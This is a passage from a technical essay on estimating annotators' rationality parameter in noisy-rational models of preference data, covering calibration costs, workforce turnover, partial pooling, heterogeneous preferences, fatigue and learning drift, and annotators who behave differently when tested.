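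Varying the tasks only partly solves the problem when following a score differs from consulting one's own values. Ten tasks with ten different tables of points would show how β varies between tables. Learning about personal values requires at least some tasks that make people use their own values, as when a household weighs a real payment against a colder evening.

The reply fails when nobody can state the reward. The calibration tasks all have stated rewards, unlike the question about the medical student, so the variation in β across them doesn't show how β will behave on that question. A researcher can still assume a wide range for β, but would be guessing how wide to make it.

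## The cost of calibrating a large and changing pool

A researcher who has found a good calibration task still has to get annotators to complete it, which might take each of them an afternoon. A project with thousands of annotators has to pay all of them for that time, as well as anyone who joins later.

### How many answers one estimate needs

How much an answer reveals about β depends on the question. Under the noisy-rational rule, the information in one comparison is

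information = Δ² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the person picks the better option. Information from separate answers adds up, and the standard error of β is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. As a fraction of β, the standard error after n answers is

relative standard error = 1 / √(n × x² × p × (1 − p))

where x = βΔ.

The best questions for estimating β have an x of about 2.4, where the person is right 92% of the time. Very hard questions reveal little because everyone answers them almost at random, whatever their β, and very easy ones because almost everyone gets them right.

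| x = βΔ | Share of right answers | Answers for a 20% error | Answers for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | about 1,600 | about 6,500 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 426 | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 127 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 57 | 228 |
| 4 | 98% | 88 | 354 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 282 | about 1,100 |

A 20% error means the standard error is a fifth of β, so about one estimate in three will be off by more than 20%.

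The formula is an approximation, and it overstates how well easy questions work. At an x of 4, about one person in five would answer all 88 questions correctly, which would make their estimated β infinite. At an x of 2.4, fewer than 1% of people would get all 57 right. A researcher who is unsure should therefore lean towards harder questions.

The best gap depends on β, which the researcher is trying to estimate. A gap of 2.4 is ideal for someone with a β of 1. At that gap, estimating β to within a 20% error takes 98 answers from a person with a β of 0.5 and 134 from a person with a β of 2. The researcher can reduce these numbers by narrowing the gap after a run of right answers and widening it after mistakes.

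### How far twenty answers go

In the earlier worked example, a person got 16 of 20 questions right with a gap of 2, which gave a β of 0.69. Each answer provides 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64 units of information, so the 20 answers provide 12.8 and the standard error is 0.28. The 95% interval for β runs from about 0.15 to 1.24. People at the bottom and top of that range would get 57% and 92% of such questions right, respectively.

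The same person then preferred C to D in 14 of 20 cases, and dividing the log-odds by the β estimate of 0.69 gave a reward gap of 1.2. Across the interval for β, the gap ranges from 0.7 to nearly 6, even before allowing for chance variation in the 20 answers.

Ghosal and colleagues nevertheless list among their practical findings that a small amount of calibration feedback gives good estimates of β. This can be true of their experiments and still be poor guidance for an annotation project, for a few reasons.

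They treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one for each step, so their twenty answers sometimes contained far more than twenty choices. Twenty demonstrations of 15 steps each, for example, would contain 300. They also report the error in β itself, not as a fraction of β. Even at the best gap, twenty comparisons leave a relative standard error of 34%. For a very noisy person with a β of 0.15, that is an error of only 0.05, which is about what their simulations produced.

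A rough estimate of β was enough for this purpose, because the harm came from assuming a β of 1 for people who were much less reliable. If someone's true β is 0.1, an estimate of 0.2 is double the true value but still far better than 1.

Twenty answers are therefore enough to tell a careless annotator from a careful one, but not to rank two fairly careful ones. If one annotator's β is 25% higher than another's, each would have to answer about 370 questions at the best gap before the difference was twice its standard error.

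### When the overhead is worth paying

Answering 57 calibration questions is 5% of the work of an annotator who goes on to give 1,000 useful labels, but 53% of the work of one who gives only 50. In the second case, the project pays for 107 answers and can use fewer than half of them.

Calibration takes longer if β differs between kinds of work. A project that collects comparisons, demonstrations and written corrections in four subject areas might need 12 values of β for each person. That would take 684 calibration answers per person, or about 34 hours at three minutes an answer. For someone who also gives 1,000 labels, calibration would be 41% of their answers. If β also drifts, the project has to repeat some of the calibration later.

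Calibration takes far fewer measurements if a change of subject alters everyone's β by the same proportion, as in the earlier example of medicine and tax. The project can then measure that proportion once and needs only one number for each person, but someone would first have to check that the proportion is the same for everyone.

The time spent on calibration could instead go to collecting more labels. Suppose all annotators have the same rewards, half have a β of 1 and half have a β of 0.5, and the questions are close calls. A system that weights every answer equally then gets 90% of the information it would get by weighting answers by β. (This is the square of the average β, 0.5625, divided by the average of β squared, 0.625.) Making up the difference takes about 11% more labels. Calibrating an annotator takes 57 answers, which is 11% of roughly 510, so calibration saves work here only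 if each annotator gives more than about 500 labels.

Calibration helps more when the pool is more uneven. If half the annotators have a β of 2 and half have a β of 0.2, equal weighting gets only 60% of the information, and calibration makes up for the answers it uses after about 85 labels. This estimate favors calibration by assuming that 57 answers reveal β exactly, but it also leaves out other benefits of knowing β, such as setting the scale of the reward or deciding whom to ask. Still, calibrating each person looks like a poor use of money when annotators are fairly similar and leave soon.

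### How fast a pool turns over

Some of the best measurements of a pool of online workers come from psychology. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, studied Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They combined seven laboratories' records of 114,460 sessions, completed by 33,408 people between January 2012 and March 2015.

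Stewart and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish they catch have marks, the lake probably holds about 500. Stewart and colleagues treated each quarter of a year as a fishing trip and used a version of the method that allows for arrivals and departures.

An average laboratory could reach an estimated 7,300 Mechanical Turk workers in any quarter, although Amazon reported 500,000 registered workers. About 26% of the reachable pool left each quarter, so half were gone after about seven months. About 1,900 new workers arrived each quarter.

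Calibrating everyone in such a pool to within 20% would take about 416,000 answers, and then about 108,000 more each quarter for newcomers. After a year, only 30% of the people calibrated in the first round would still be in it.

The average worker also took part in only 3.4 sessions for these laboratories over three years. A typical session lasted 4.4 minutes, so the total was about 15 minutes. Fifty-seven calibration questions could easily take longer.

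However, some workers came back often. In one of the laboratories, only 27% of sessions came from people who did just one session there. A project with a similar pattern could calibrate only its regulars, who complete most of the tasks, and treat everyone else as a group. That seems much better than calibrating people as they arrive, since nobody knows then who will stay.

Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, also found that the overall population stayed fairly stable as people came and went. They estimated a worker's half-life at 12 to 18 months, about twice the other estimate. The two estimates may be measuring different things, since someone can stop doing psychology experiments, and so leave the laboratories' pool, but still label photographs on the website.

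These numbers are about a decade old, and they describe people who picked up small tasks when they liked. A contractor who trains chatbots full time might give thousands of labels, which would make the overhead of calibrating them minor. The seven-month half-life is a reason to measure turnover before planning a calibration phase, but it isn't a good estimate for every project.

A company may also learn from its ordinary users, who can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. Someone who does this three times a year will never give enough ratings for a project to estimate their individual reliability, and few customers would sit through 57 practice questions. The project can only estimate the reliability of such users as a group.

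A project that hires its annotators can avoid much of the calibration expense by hiring fewer of them. To get 50,000 labels, it needs 2,850 calibration answers if 50 people provide 1,000 labels each, but 57,000 if 1,000 people provide 50 each. But 50 people represent fewer points of view, which matters little when they are judging whether a program works and much more when they are judging which joke is funnier.

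### Borrowing from the group

If a project can't collect many answers from each person, it can also draw on everyone else's. Partial pooling estimates each person's β as a value between the one fitted to their own answers and the group's average. *PEBS*, mentioned earlier, does something similar for how raters use a scale.

It is easiest to work with the logarithm of β, because β can't be negative. The weight on the person's own estimate is

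weight = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of log β across the group and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate of log β, which is about the same as the relative standard error above. The rest of the weight goes to the group's average.

Suppose the typical β in a pool is 1 and τ is 0.5, so that about two-thirds of annotators have a β between 0.6 and 1.65. The person who got 16 out of 20 right has an estimated β of 0.69 from their own answers, with a relative error of 40%. Pooling gives those answers a weight of 0.61, which raises the estimate to 0.80 and reduces the error to 31%. Pooling also gives a finite estimate for perfect scores. In this pool, the most likely β for someone who got all 20 right is about 1.7.

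Partial pooling saves more answers when annotators are more alike. With a τ of 0.5, information about the group replaces about nine answers from each person, so reaching a 20% error takes 48 answers instead of 57. If the annotators were more similar, with a τ of 0.25, it would take only 21. However, there is also less to gain from telling annotators apart when they are similar.

Pooling can also misjudge outliers in an unsafe direction, by making a careless annotator look more reliable than they are. Suppose an annotator with a β of 0.2 joins the same pool, answers five questions with a gap of 2, and gets three right. The pooled estimate is 0.70, more than three times the true value, because five answers aren't enough to outweigh the group's higher average. A project that expects some spammers should model them as a separate group instead of assuming that everyone varies around one average.

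### Calibrating only a sample

A project can also calibrate some of its annotators and apply the result to the rest. If it gave 57 questions to 100 people from a pool of 7,300, it would collect 5,700 answers instead of 416,000. If τ is 0.5, it could then estimate the typical β to within about 5%. Collecting the same 5,700 answers from 570 people would narrow that to about 3%, if the researcher fits all the answers together.

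The sample has to resemble the pool, and a sample of volunteers may not. Stewart and colleagues found that tasks with few places reached a population of about 3,400 workers, while tasks with many places reached about 11,400. They suggest that the most active workers take new tasks quickly and crowd out the others. A project that advertised 100 places in a calibration test would probably fill them with its most active annotators.

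Difallah and colleagues show how to estimate and correct for the fact that some demographic groups are more likely than others to take a survey. This correction helps if careful and careless people differ in age or nationality, but not if the careful ones are just more willing to take tests. Choosing people at random and slipping the test questions into their normal work would be better than any correction afterwards.

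The pool also keeps changing after people are chosen. Last year's sample still describes the group well if newcomers resemble the people they replace, even though most of its members have left. But a project that has since moved from university students to retired nurses needs a new sample. Calibrating 100 newcomers each quarter would reveal such a change at a modest cost.

### Why one β for everyone does not fit

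A mixture of people with different values of β doesn't behave like a single person with the average β. This is a problem for the simplest use of a sample, which is to apply its average β to everyone.

Suppose half the annotators in a pool have a β of 1 and half have a β of 0.5. When the reward gap between two options is 1, the two groups pick the better option 73% and 62% of the time, or 68% overall. A single person would need a β of 0.74 to match that. When the gap is 4, the groups are right 98% and 88% of the time, or 93% overall, which corresponds to a β of 0.65. At wider gaps, the matching β approaches 0.5, because the less reliable half make nearly all the remaining mistakes.

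The difference between 0.74 and 0.65 is small enough to ignore in most projects, but such differences become serious when annotators vary more. If half have a β of 2 and half a β of 0.2, the pool behaves like one person with a β of 0.92 when the gap is 1 and 0.42 when the gap is 4.

Suppose a system uses these annotators to learn about restaurants and sets β to 0.92 for everyone. A decent restaurant is worth 1 point more than staying at home, and the system learns this correctly. An excellent restaurant is worth 4 points more, but the system learns a value of only 1.8, because the annotators make more mistakes than a β of 0.92 predicts for such a wide gap. If the excellent restaurant has a 40% chance of a free table, and the person goes home if there isn't one, trying it is worth 1.6 points on average, which is more than the decent restaurant is worth. The system values the attempt at only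 0.7 points, so it sends the person to the decent restaurant.

The system would still have ranked the two restaurants correctly, because every question went to the same mixture of people, but its estimate of how far apart they are would have been wrong.

A project can avoid the error if it keeps the whole distribution of β from its sample, not just the average. It then knows that half the pool has a β of 2 and half has a β of 0.2, so it can calculate that the pool should be right 84% of the time when the gap is 4. When it sees an 84% success rate, it can correctly infer a gap of 4. This method works well when nobody can calibrate people one by one, provided that those people agree about what is better.

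It is hard to know how much reliability varies in real pools. Freedman and colleagues criticise three well-known chatbot and summarisation projects for assuming a single annotator even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. But disagreement of this size doesn't show that people differ, because two annotators who both have a β of 1 will disagree 30% of the time when the rewards of the two options differ by 1.5. To learn whether some people are more reliable than others, a project needs several answers from each person.

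### When people also want different things

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model of a single noisy-rational chooser can't always reproduce the choices of a pool of people with different rewards.

This is because log-odds add up for a single chooser. If A beats B with log-odds of 2 and B beats C with log-odds of 1, then A must beat C with log-odds of 3. The mixture with β values of 1 and 0.5 breaks this pattern. Its log-odds are 0.74 for a gap of 1 and 2.04 for a gap of 3, which add up to 2.78, but its log-odds for a gap of 4 are only 2.61. Shirali and colleagues consider people who differ in what they want, but their result also covers people who differ in reliability, because choices depend only on the product of β and the reward.

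More worryingly, they prove that if answers are anonymous, so that nobody knows which ones came from the same person, no method can reliably learn which option has the highest average reward, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, 90% of people prefer the second of two options by half a point, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the first by 10.5 points. On average the first option is clearly better. Yet the second wins 56% of the votes, as it would if everybody preferred it by about a quarter of a point.

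Calibrating a sample doesn't solve this. Everyone in the sample pursues the same calibration reward, so the offended people look like anyone else. The distribution of β would be correct, but it would not show that some of the votes against the second answer came from people who hated it.

Shirali and colleagues show that a project can partly correct the learned reward if it records which pairs of answers came from the same person. The project can train a model to predict both answers together, use the model to estimate how much people differ on any given question, and base the correction on that estimate. This adds almost no cost because annotators don't have to answer any extra questions.

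Linking is more useful for finding disagreements about values than for finding differences in reliability. Suppose half of a group pick an answer 97% of the time and the other half pick it 37% of the time. If people answered twice without remembering their first answer, about 25 linked pairs would usually be enough to see that the group is divided. Suppose instead that the halves differ in reliability, with β values of 1 and 0.5. With a gap of 4, they choose the better answer 98% and 88% of the time, and seeing that difference would take about 2,500 pairs.

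A full correction requires much more data. Shirali and colleagues describe a method that collects an answer from every type of person on every question and learns only from the questions on which all types agree. They tested it on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Their method agreed with the true average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary reward learning.

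The improvement is worth having, but the simulated users answered each question as many times as it took for all three to agree, and real people would charge for the extra answers. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains a chatbot directly on the answers can find the right policy only if it ignores every question with a disagreement. With four types who each pick the same answer 73% of the time, it would have to discard 71% of the questions. They suggest it may be more practical to learn a separate reward for each type and then average them.

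### Learning about a newcomer from a few answers

If a quarter of the pool changes every few months, a project that learns a separate reward for each person has to keep learning new ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a way to do this with little work. The project first learns a small set of basic rewards from a large group of annotators, then describes each person by how much weight they give to each basic reward. When somebody new arrives, the basic rewards stay fixed and the project only has to learn that person's weights.

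In Freedman's demonstration, the basic rewards are six moral concerns, including care, equality, loyalty and respect for authority. The annotators are simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries who compare answers to questions about topics such as marriage and witchcraft. Freedman's illustrated fits use 20 comparisons per person. The learned rewards order 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the person's true reward. Freedman also cites a result by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough.

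This is encouraging for ten or twenty answers, but the test was easy. The simulated people cared about exactly the six things the system could represent, and the system knew how strongly each answer expressed them. A real newcomer who cares about something else, such as whether an answer is funny, would be harder to describe, and more answers of the same kind wouldn't help.

The method avoids calibration because it uses only each person's ranking of the chatbot's possible answers. The system derives each person's vote from their learned reward, and doubling all of their weights doesn't change that vote. Freedman points out that the overall size of the weights acts as β when the system fits them.

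That size doesn't measure a newcomer's reliability alone, because it also depends on how much they care. Twenty comparisons determine it no better than they determine β. The fitting procedure also includes a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, more strongly when there are few answers. With a single weight, Freedman's penalty and a gap of 2 on every question, a person who gets 16 of 20 questions right gets a weight of 0.64, while one who gets 4 of 5 right gets 0.54. The newcomer seems less reliable only because they have answered fewer questions, though the penalty at least makes their reliability look too low rather than too high.

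Equal votes suit questions about values, where a project may want everyone to count equally, but they waste expertise when a question has a right answer. Three careless people judging a proof can outvote one expert. To prevent this, a project needs some idea of who is reliable.

Freedman also works out how long to keep people on the jury. Keeping them longer makes the jury larger and less subject to chance, but its longest-serving members represent the population as it was when they were recruited. If the population's values shift by at most δ between rounds of recruitment, keeping jurors for ω rounds adds an error of at most (ω − 1)δ/2, which is 2δ for five rounds and 4δ for nine. The bound is the same whether the population changes because people leave or because they change their minds, so a project can use it without finding out which.

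## Rationality that changes with fatigue and learning

People who stay in a pool also change, tiring during a shift and getting better at the work over their first days or weeks. A β measured once will be too high for someone who has tired since then and too low for someone who has improved.

Suppose an annotator's β is 1 when they are fresh and falls to 0.5 by late afternoon. When the reward gap is 1, the tired annotator picks the better option 62% of the time, but the system still uses a β of 1 and predicts 73%. It therefore gives each late answer a weight of 1 in log-odds, when the correct weight is 0.5. If the annotator favours the apple in six late answers and the banana in two, the system will assign a 98% probability to the apple being better. With the correct β, it would assign 88%.

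A system that has to learn the size of the gap would instead underestimate it. If it sees a 62% success rate and assumes a β of 1, it infers a gap of 0.5, half the true size. An annotator who judges restaurants in the morning and museums in the afternoon would make the museums look more alike than they are.

For a novice who improves after calibration, the errors go the other way. Suppose someone's β was 0.5 on their first day and has since risen to 1. They now answer 73% of questions with a gap of 1 correctly, but a system still using 0.5 infers a gap of 2. It also gives each answer half the weight it should, so it asks more questions than it needs to. Since overestimating β usually does more harm than underestimating it, a project should worry more about people who tire after calibration than about people who improve.

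Learning and fatigue can both affect the same person. A newcomer might have a β of 0.6 on their first morning and, by the third week, 1.2 in the mornings and 0.6 in the late afternoons. The original estimate would then be half the true value for the mornings and correct for the late afternoons only by luck.

### What has changed when the answers change

An annotator can start giving different answers while choosing as carefully as before, with the same β. They may come to dislike exclamation marks after reading hundreds of cheerful replies, or start to interpret "helpful" in the instructions as "thorough".

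A researcher can tell some of these changes apart by collecting enough answers about the same pairs early and late. Suppose an annotator's morning log-odds on three pairs are 2, 1 and 0.6. If only β has halved, the afternoon log-odds will be 1, 0.5 and 0.3. If the afternoon log-odds are instead 2, −0.5 and 0.6, the annotator is as consistent as before but now prefers the other option in the second pair.

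Economists who analyse choice surveys call β the "scale", and can compare its value in early and late questions without knowing anyone's rewards. For example, commuters might choose between journeys that differ in price and duration. In the early questions, each extra euro lowers the log-odds of choosing a journey by 0.4, and each extra minute lowers it by 0.1. In the late questions, the figures are 0.2 and 0.05. A minute is worth 25 cents in both cases, so the simplest explanation is that the commuters' preferences are the same and β has halved.

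If the late figures were 0.4 and 0.05, a minute would be worth only 12.5 cents. The commuters may have become more patient, or they may have stopped reading the column of journey times. We can't tell which from the choices alone, and we also can't tell whether β fell or the commuters cared less about everything.

Known-reward questions avoid part of this problem because the researcher sets the rewards, so a drop in accuracy must come from noise or from misunderstanding the scoring rule. But an annotator's own tastes could change while they kept answering these questions perfectly.

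Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift the preferences of many annotators in the same direction. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but offer no data. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who label harmful content, and less of it concerns people who rank replies.

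The distinction they draw is still useful. Suppose annotators have a β of 1 and prefer a candid reply to a comforting one by 1 point when calm, but prefer the comforting one by the same amount under strain. If 30% of the answers come from strained annotators, annotators choose the candid reply 59% of the time, and the system learns that it is better by 0.37 points. If 60% do, they choose it only 45% of the time, so the system wrongly ranks the comforting reply higher.

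If strain only made people answer more randomly, the candid reply would still win 66% and 59% of the time in these two cases, and the system would rank the replies correctly. Noise shrinks the learned gap between the replies, but a shared change in preferences can reverse it. If that happens, collecting more answers under the same conditions would make the system more confident in the wrong ranking.

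### Evidence that people drift

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers sorted small pictures into ten categories, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Each worker labelled 200 pictures, with 10 attention checks mixed in. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on the first hundred pictures with their accuracy on the second hundred. Only 18 workers, or 0.7%, got worse by more than 10 percentage points.

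They then chose three of the 18 for their experiments because these people's accuracy changed in distinctive ways. One was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around pictures 100 to 120 and then recovered completely. The third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. These three are examples of what drift can look like and can't be used to estimate how common it is.

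Other annotators stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures did not cause the drops. But some of the 18 may have got worse by chance. Counting how many people improved by more than 10 points would help show how often that happens.

Half of the 18 passed the attention checks, which had a pass mark of 75%. The mark covers the whole session, so someone can pass even if their attention drops partway through. If five checks fall in each half, someone who passes all of the first five and 60% of the rest will score 8 out of 10 on average. To notice drift, a project has to look at when people fail the checks as well as how many they fail.

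The 0.7% figure may also understate how often β changes. The pictures were easy, and people labelled 94.9% correctly on average. On easy questions, β can fall a long way before many errors appear. With two options, for example, someone who starts at 99.9% accuracy will still be right 97% of the time after their β halves. A session of 200 pictures is also much less tiring than a day of comparing long chatbot answers.

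The changes are clearer in longer and harder work. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. This looks like fatigue, but it doesn't by itself show that β fell, because a radiologist who becomes more willing to call a scan suspicious will clear fewer healthy cases while catching more cancers.

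They also describe an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which compared each report with the final version after a senior colleague's review. The two versions became less alike over the working day, with a partial recovery around midday that grew weaker towards the end of the week. Similarity is only a rough measure of accuracy, and harder cases may arrive later in the day, but the midday recovery fits well with fatigue as a cause.

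The evidence from annotation over several weeks is harder to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give.

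The students also repeated the same label in longer runs as the work went on. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, although the trend was weaker for one student. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

That may be right, but a change in the tweets could have a similar effect. About 15% of the tweets in the final dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets with this mix arrived in random order, a careful annotator would produce runs of identical labels with an average length of about 1.6. If the later tweets were 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral, the average would be about 1.8. The students could also have produced longer runs by calling more borderline tweets neutral over time.

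The time between the students' answers predicted agreement better. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Working speed did not explain the decline, because agreement fell most sharply after the students had sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9 and their speed had levelled off.

The long gaps mostly came in the later batches, when the students had tests and deadlines, so the effects of time, fatigue and distraction are hard to separate. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together, so some of their agreement could come from talking.

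Most of the disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. The students' labels may have become noisier, but it seems at least as likely that each student settled on a slightly different idea of where neutral ends. If so, recalibrating β would help less than going over the instructions together again.

### Evidence that people stay steady

One way to check for drift is to show people the same items again. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had two annotators judge 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate, or say they were unsure. Each annotator later saw 80 of their early items again without warning. One gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67.

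The first annotator's labels changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, so these changes show no trend. The second annotator's changed to "annoying" twice and never away from it. The annotators labelled two batches on different days. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses in papers from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The first annotator's figures were 11.5% and 11.6%, but rose to 17.9% in a further set from the same kind of papers. Zamaraeva and colleagues think that this annotator may have become more sensitive to the phrase.

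These results suggest that both annotators' standards were fairly stable, with some shift in what annoyed them, but they don't show that β was stable. Suppose someone chooses their preferred option 90% of the time in the morning and 70% in the afternoon. If they see the same question once in each period, their two answers will match 66% of the time, the same rate as if they had chosen their preferred option about 78% of the time all day. To tell these cases apart, a project would have to repeat some questions within the morning and others within the afternoon, then compare how often the answers match in each period.

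The CIFAR-10H data provide stronger evidence of steady accuracy, since fewer than 1% of the workers had their accuracy fall by more than 10 points on questions with known answers. Large drops therefore look rare in short sessions of easy work. It's uncertain how far this extends to a full day of difficult comparisons, because none of these studies measured β itself over such a day.

### Modelling the learning

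Instead of measuring a novice's β again and again, a system can try to model what the novice is learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who is still finding out which films they like. In one of their models, β stays fixed and the person's estimate of the reward changes:

P(option a at time t) ∝ exp(β × R̂ₜ(a))

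where R̂ₜ(a) is how good the person thinks option a is at time t. The model assumes that these estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough for the average error to shrink towards zero.

Suppose a viewer has a β of 1 and enjoys thrillers 2 points more than romances. At first they think the difference is only 0.5, so they choose a thriller 62% of the time. Once they know their taste, they choose one 88% of the time. An observer who assumed the viewer had always known their taste would conclude that β had risen from 0.25 to 1.

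For this pair of options, the two explanations fit the choices equally well unless the viewer starts out believing that romances are better. Such a viewer picks the romance more than half the time, which no β of zero or more can explain if thrillers really are better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover such a learner's rewards from how often the person has chosen each option so far. The observer finds the rewards for which the noisy-rational rule gives those frequencies. If the viewer chooses thrillers 62% of the time in the first 100 choices and 88% in the next 900, the overall share is 85%, which gives an estimated gap of 1.77. After 10,000 choices, the estimate is 1.98, because the early choices make up so little of the record.

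The method accounts for the learning but does not solve the original calibration problem, because it still requires a known value of β. It also fixes the sum of all the rewards, because adding the same amount to each would leave the choices unchanged.

They also consider a much weaker assumption about the learner, that the person's average loss from choosing worse options shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best by guessing whatever the person chose last. But no method is guaranteed to show how much better that option is. Once someone has settled on thrillers, their choices give no further information about whether they find romances slightly worse or unbearable.

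This paper is theoretical and has no human participants, and its model leaves out fatigue. Its assumptions suit film viewers better than annotators, because viewers find out whether they enjoyed the film they chose, while annotators often get no feedback on their answers. Without feedback, their idea of what makes a good answer may never approach the truth.

### Warm-up and breaks

Practice often helps most at the beginning. Mou and colleagues use a standard formula for this, the power law of practice:

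accuracy after t tries = ceiling − (ceiling − starting accuracy) × t^(−c)

where c sets how fast the person improves. Suppose someone starts at 60%, can eventually reach 90%, and has a c of 0.5. They reach 75% by the fourth question, 87% by the hundredth and 88.5% by the four-hundredth.

If every question has a gap of 1, this person's β at the four-hundredth question is 2.04. Calibrating on their first 20 questions would give about 1.30, which is 36% too low. Calibrating on 20 questions after a warm-up of 50 would give about 1.83, which is 10% too low. The warm-up can use ordinary questions, and the project can keep the answers but give them less weight.

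A warm-up does nothing about fatigue later in the shift, but breaks might help. The trainee radiologists appeared to recover somewhat around lunchtime, though less so late in the week. It's hard to say how much an annotator would gain from a break, because these data are about medical reports and the recovery was only partial. Over breaks of several days, people may also forget where they drew the line between two labels, as the students labelling tweets may have done.

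An easy precaution is to spread the calibration questions over a whole shift instead of asking them all at nine in the morning. The resulting β will still be too low for the hours when people are fresh and too high for the hours when they are tired, but a β measured only in the morning would be too high for nearly the whole shift.

### Recalibrating and tracking β

A project team can also keep measuring β by mixing a few known-reward questions into the work, but it then has to decide how many past answers to use. An estimate from the last ten answers is up to date but very uncertain. Using the last hundred makes the estimate more precise, but it then describes the person as they were some time ago.

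Suppose one question in 20 is a calibration question with the best gap for measuring β, and β falls steadily, halving over 1,000 answers. The table below shows the errors in log β, where an error of 0.1 means β is off by about 10%.

| Latest calibration answers used | Error from chance | Error from being out of date | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 29 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
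| 57 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The best choice here is about 29 answers, and the estimate is still typically off by about a third. Doubling the number of calibration questions reduces the combined error only to 0.27. If β takes 10,000 answers to halve, the project can use about 133 answers and reduce the error to 0.16. Tracking one person's β therefore works fairly well when it changes slowly but poorly when it changes within a single shift.

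If annotators tend to tire in similar ways, a project can pool their answers to estimate drift. Suppose 200 people each answer five calibration questions in the morning and five in the afternoon. Five answers are almost no use for estimating one person's β, but pooling everyone's answers can give an estimate of how much the typical β falls during the day, with a standard error of about 7%. The project could then lower everyone's afternoon β by the estimated proportion. This would be wrong for people who work best in the afternoon, but it's probably better than assuming nobody gets tired.

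Mou and colleagues tested a related idea with a system that labels some pictures itself and passes the rest to a person. They simulated people whose accuracy followed the curves of the three chosen annotators. One version of the system ignored time. Another learned how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session. They ran this second version both with and without feedback on whether the person's earlier answers were right. The figures are the share of pictures that the system and the person together labelled correctly.

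| Simulated annotator | Ignores time | Learns the usual pattern, no feedback | Learns the pattern and gets feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines sharply after 120 pictures | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Has a temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Improves, then declines and partly recovers | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Nearly all of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest was too uncertain to count as a gain. But the system had learned each annotator's own pattern in advance, which isn't possible for a new annotator. Feedback helped more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, adding as much as 0.58 percentage points in a test where accuracy fell by 15 points.

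Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist's working week, using the pattern from the trainees' reports. They stretched the pattern to cover accuracies from 69.5% to 88.5%, but the drift was still too small to change which cases the system should pass on, so they exaggerated it further. When drift is too small to affect those decisions, a project might reasonably skip tracking it.

*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) chooses annotators partly by their mood and tiredness. This reduced errors in simulations, but the simulations assumed that tiredness lowers performance by 2% or 4%.

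Tracking can also fail to detect recovery, because a system that stops sending questions to someone who seems tired gets no new answers from them. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending that person an occasional case to check. This produces a few poor answers, but it prevents a bad half hour from excluding someone for the rest of the day.

Known-reward questions won't reveal a change in what annotators want, however often a project asks them, because someone who has grown tired of cheerful replies can still add up points correctly. To detect the change, the project would have to repeat some ordinary questions from earlier in the work and check whether the new answers differ in a consistent direction.

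## People who act differently when they know they are tested

Tracking someone's β with known-reward questions works only if they answer those questions the way they answer everything else. An annotator who notices a test may slow down and reread, and the measured β then describes how they work when they think somebody is checking. Researchers call this change reactivity.

### What a project can hide

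A gold question can look exactly like the items around it. For example, annotators who choose the more accurate of two contract summaries need no new instructions to judge a pair in which one summary has a planted wrong date.

A calibration reward like the one Ghosal and colleagues used is usually impossible to hide. Annotators won't give a flat exactly 3 points for a balcony unless told to, and once they hear the rule, they know this isn't their usual job. The reward can be hidden only when the correct answer already follows from their ordinary instructions.

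Many projects must therefore choose between hidden gold questions and announced rewards. With hidden questions, the reward gap is usually unknown, so a project can estimate the ratio between two annotators' β values but not the values themselves. Announcing the reward supplies the gap, but the person then knows they are being tested.

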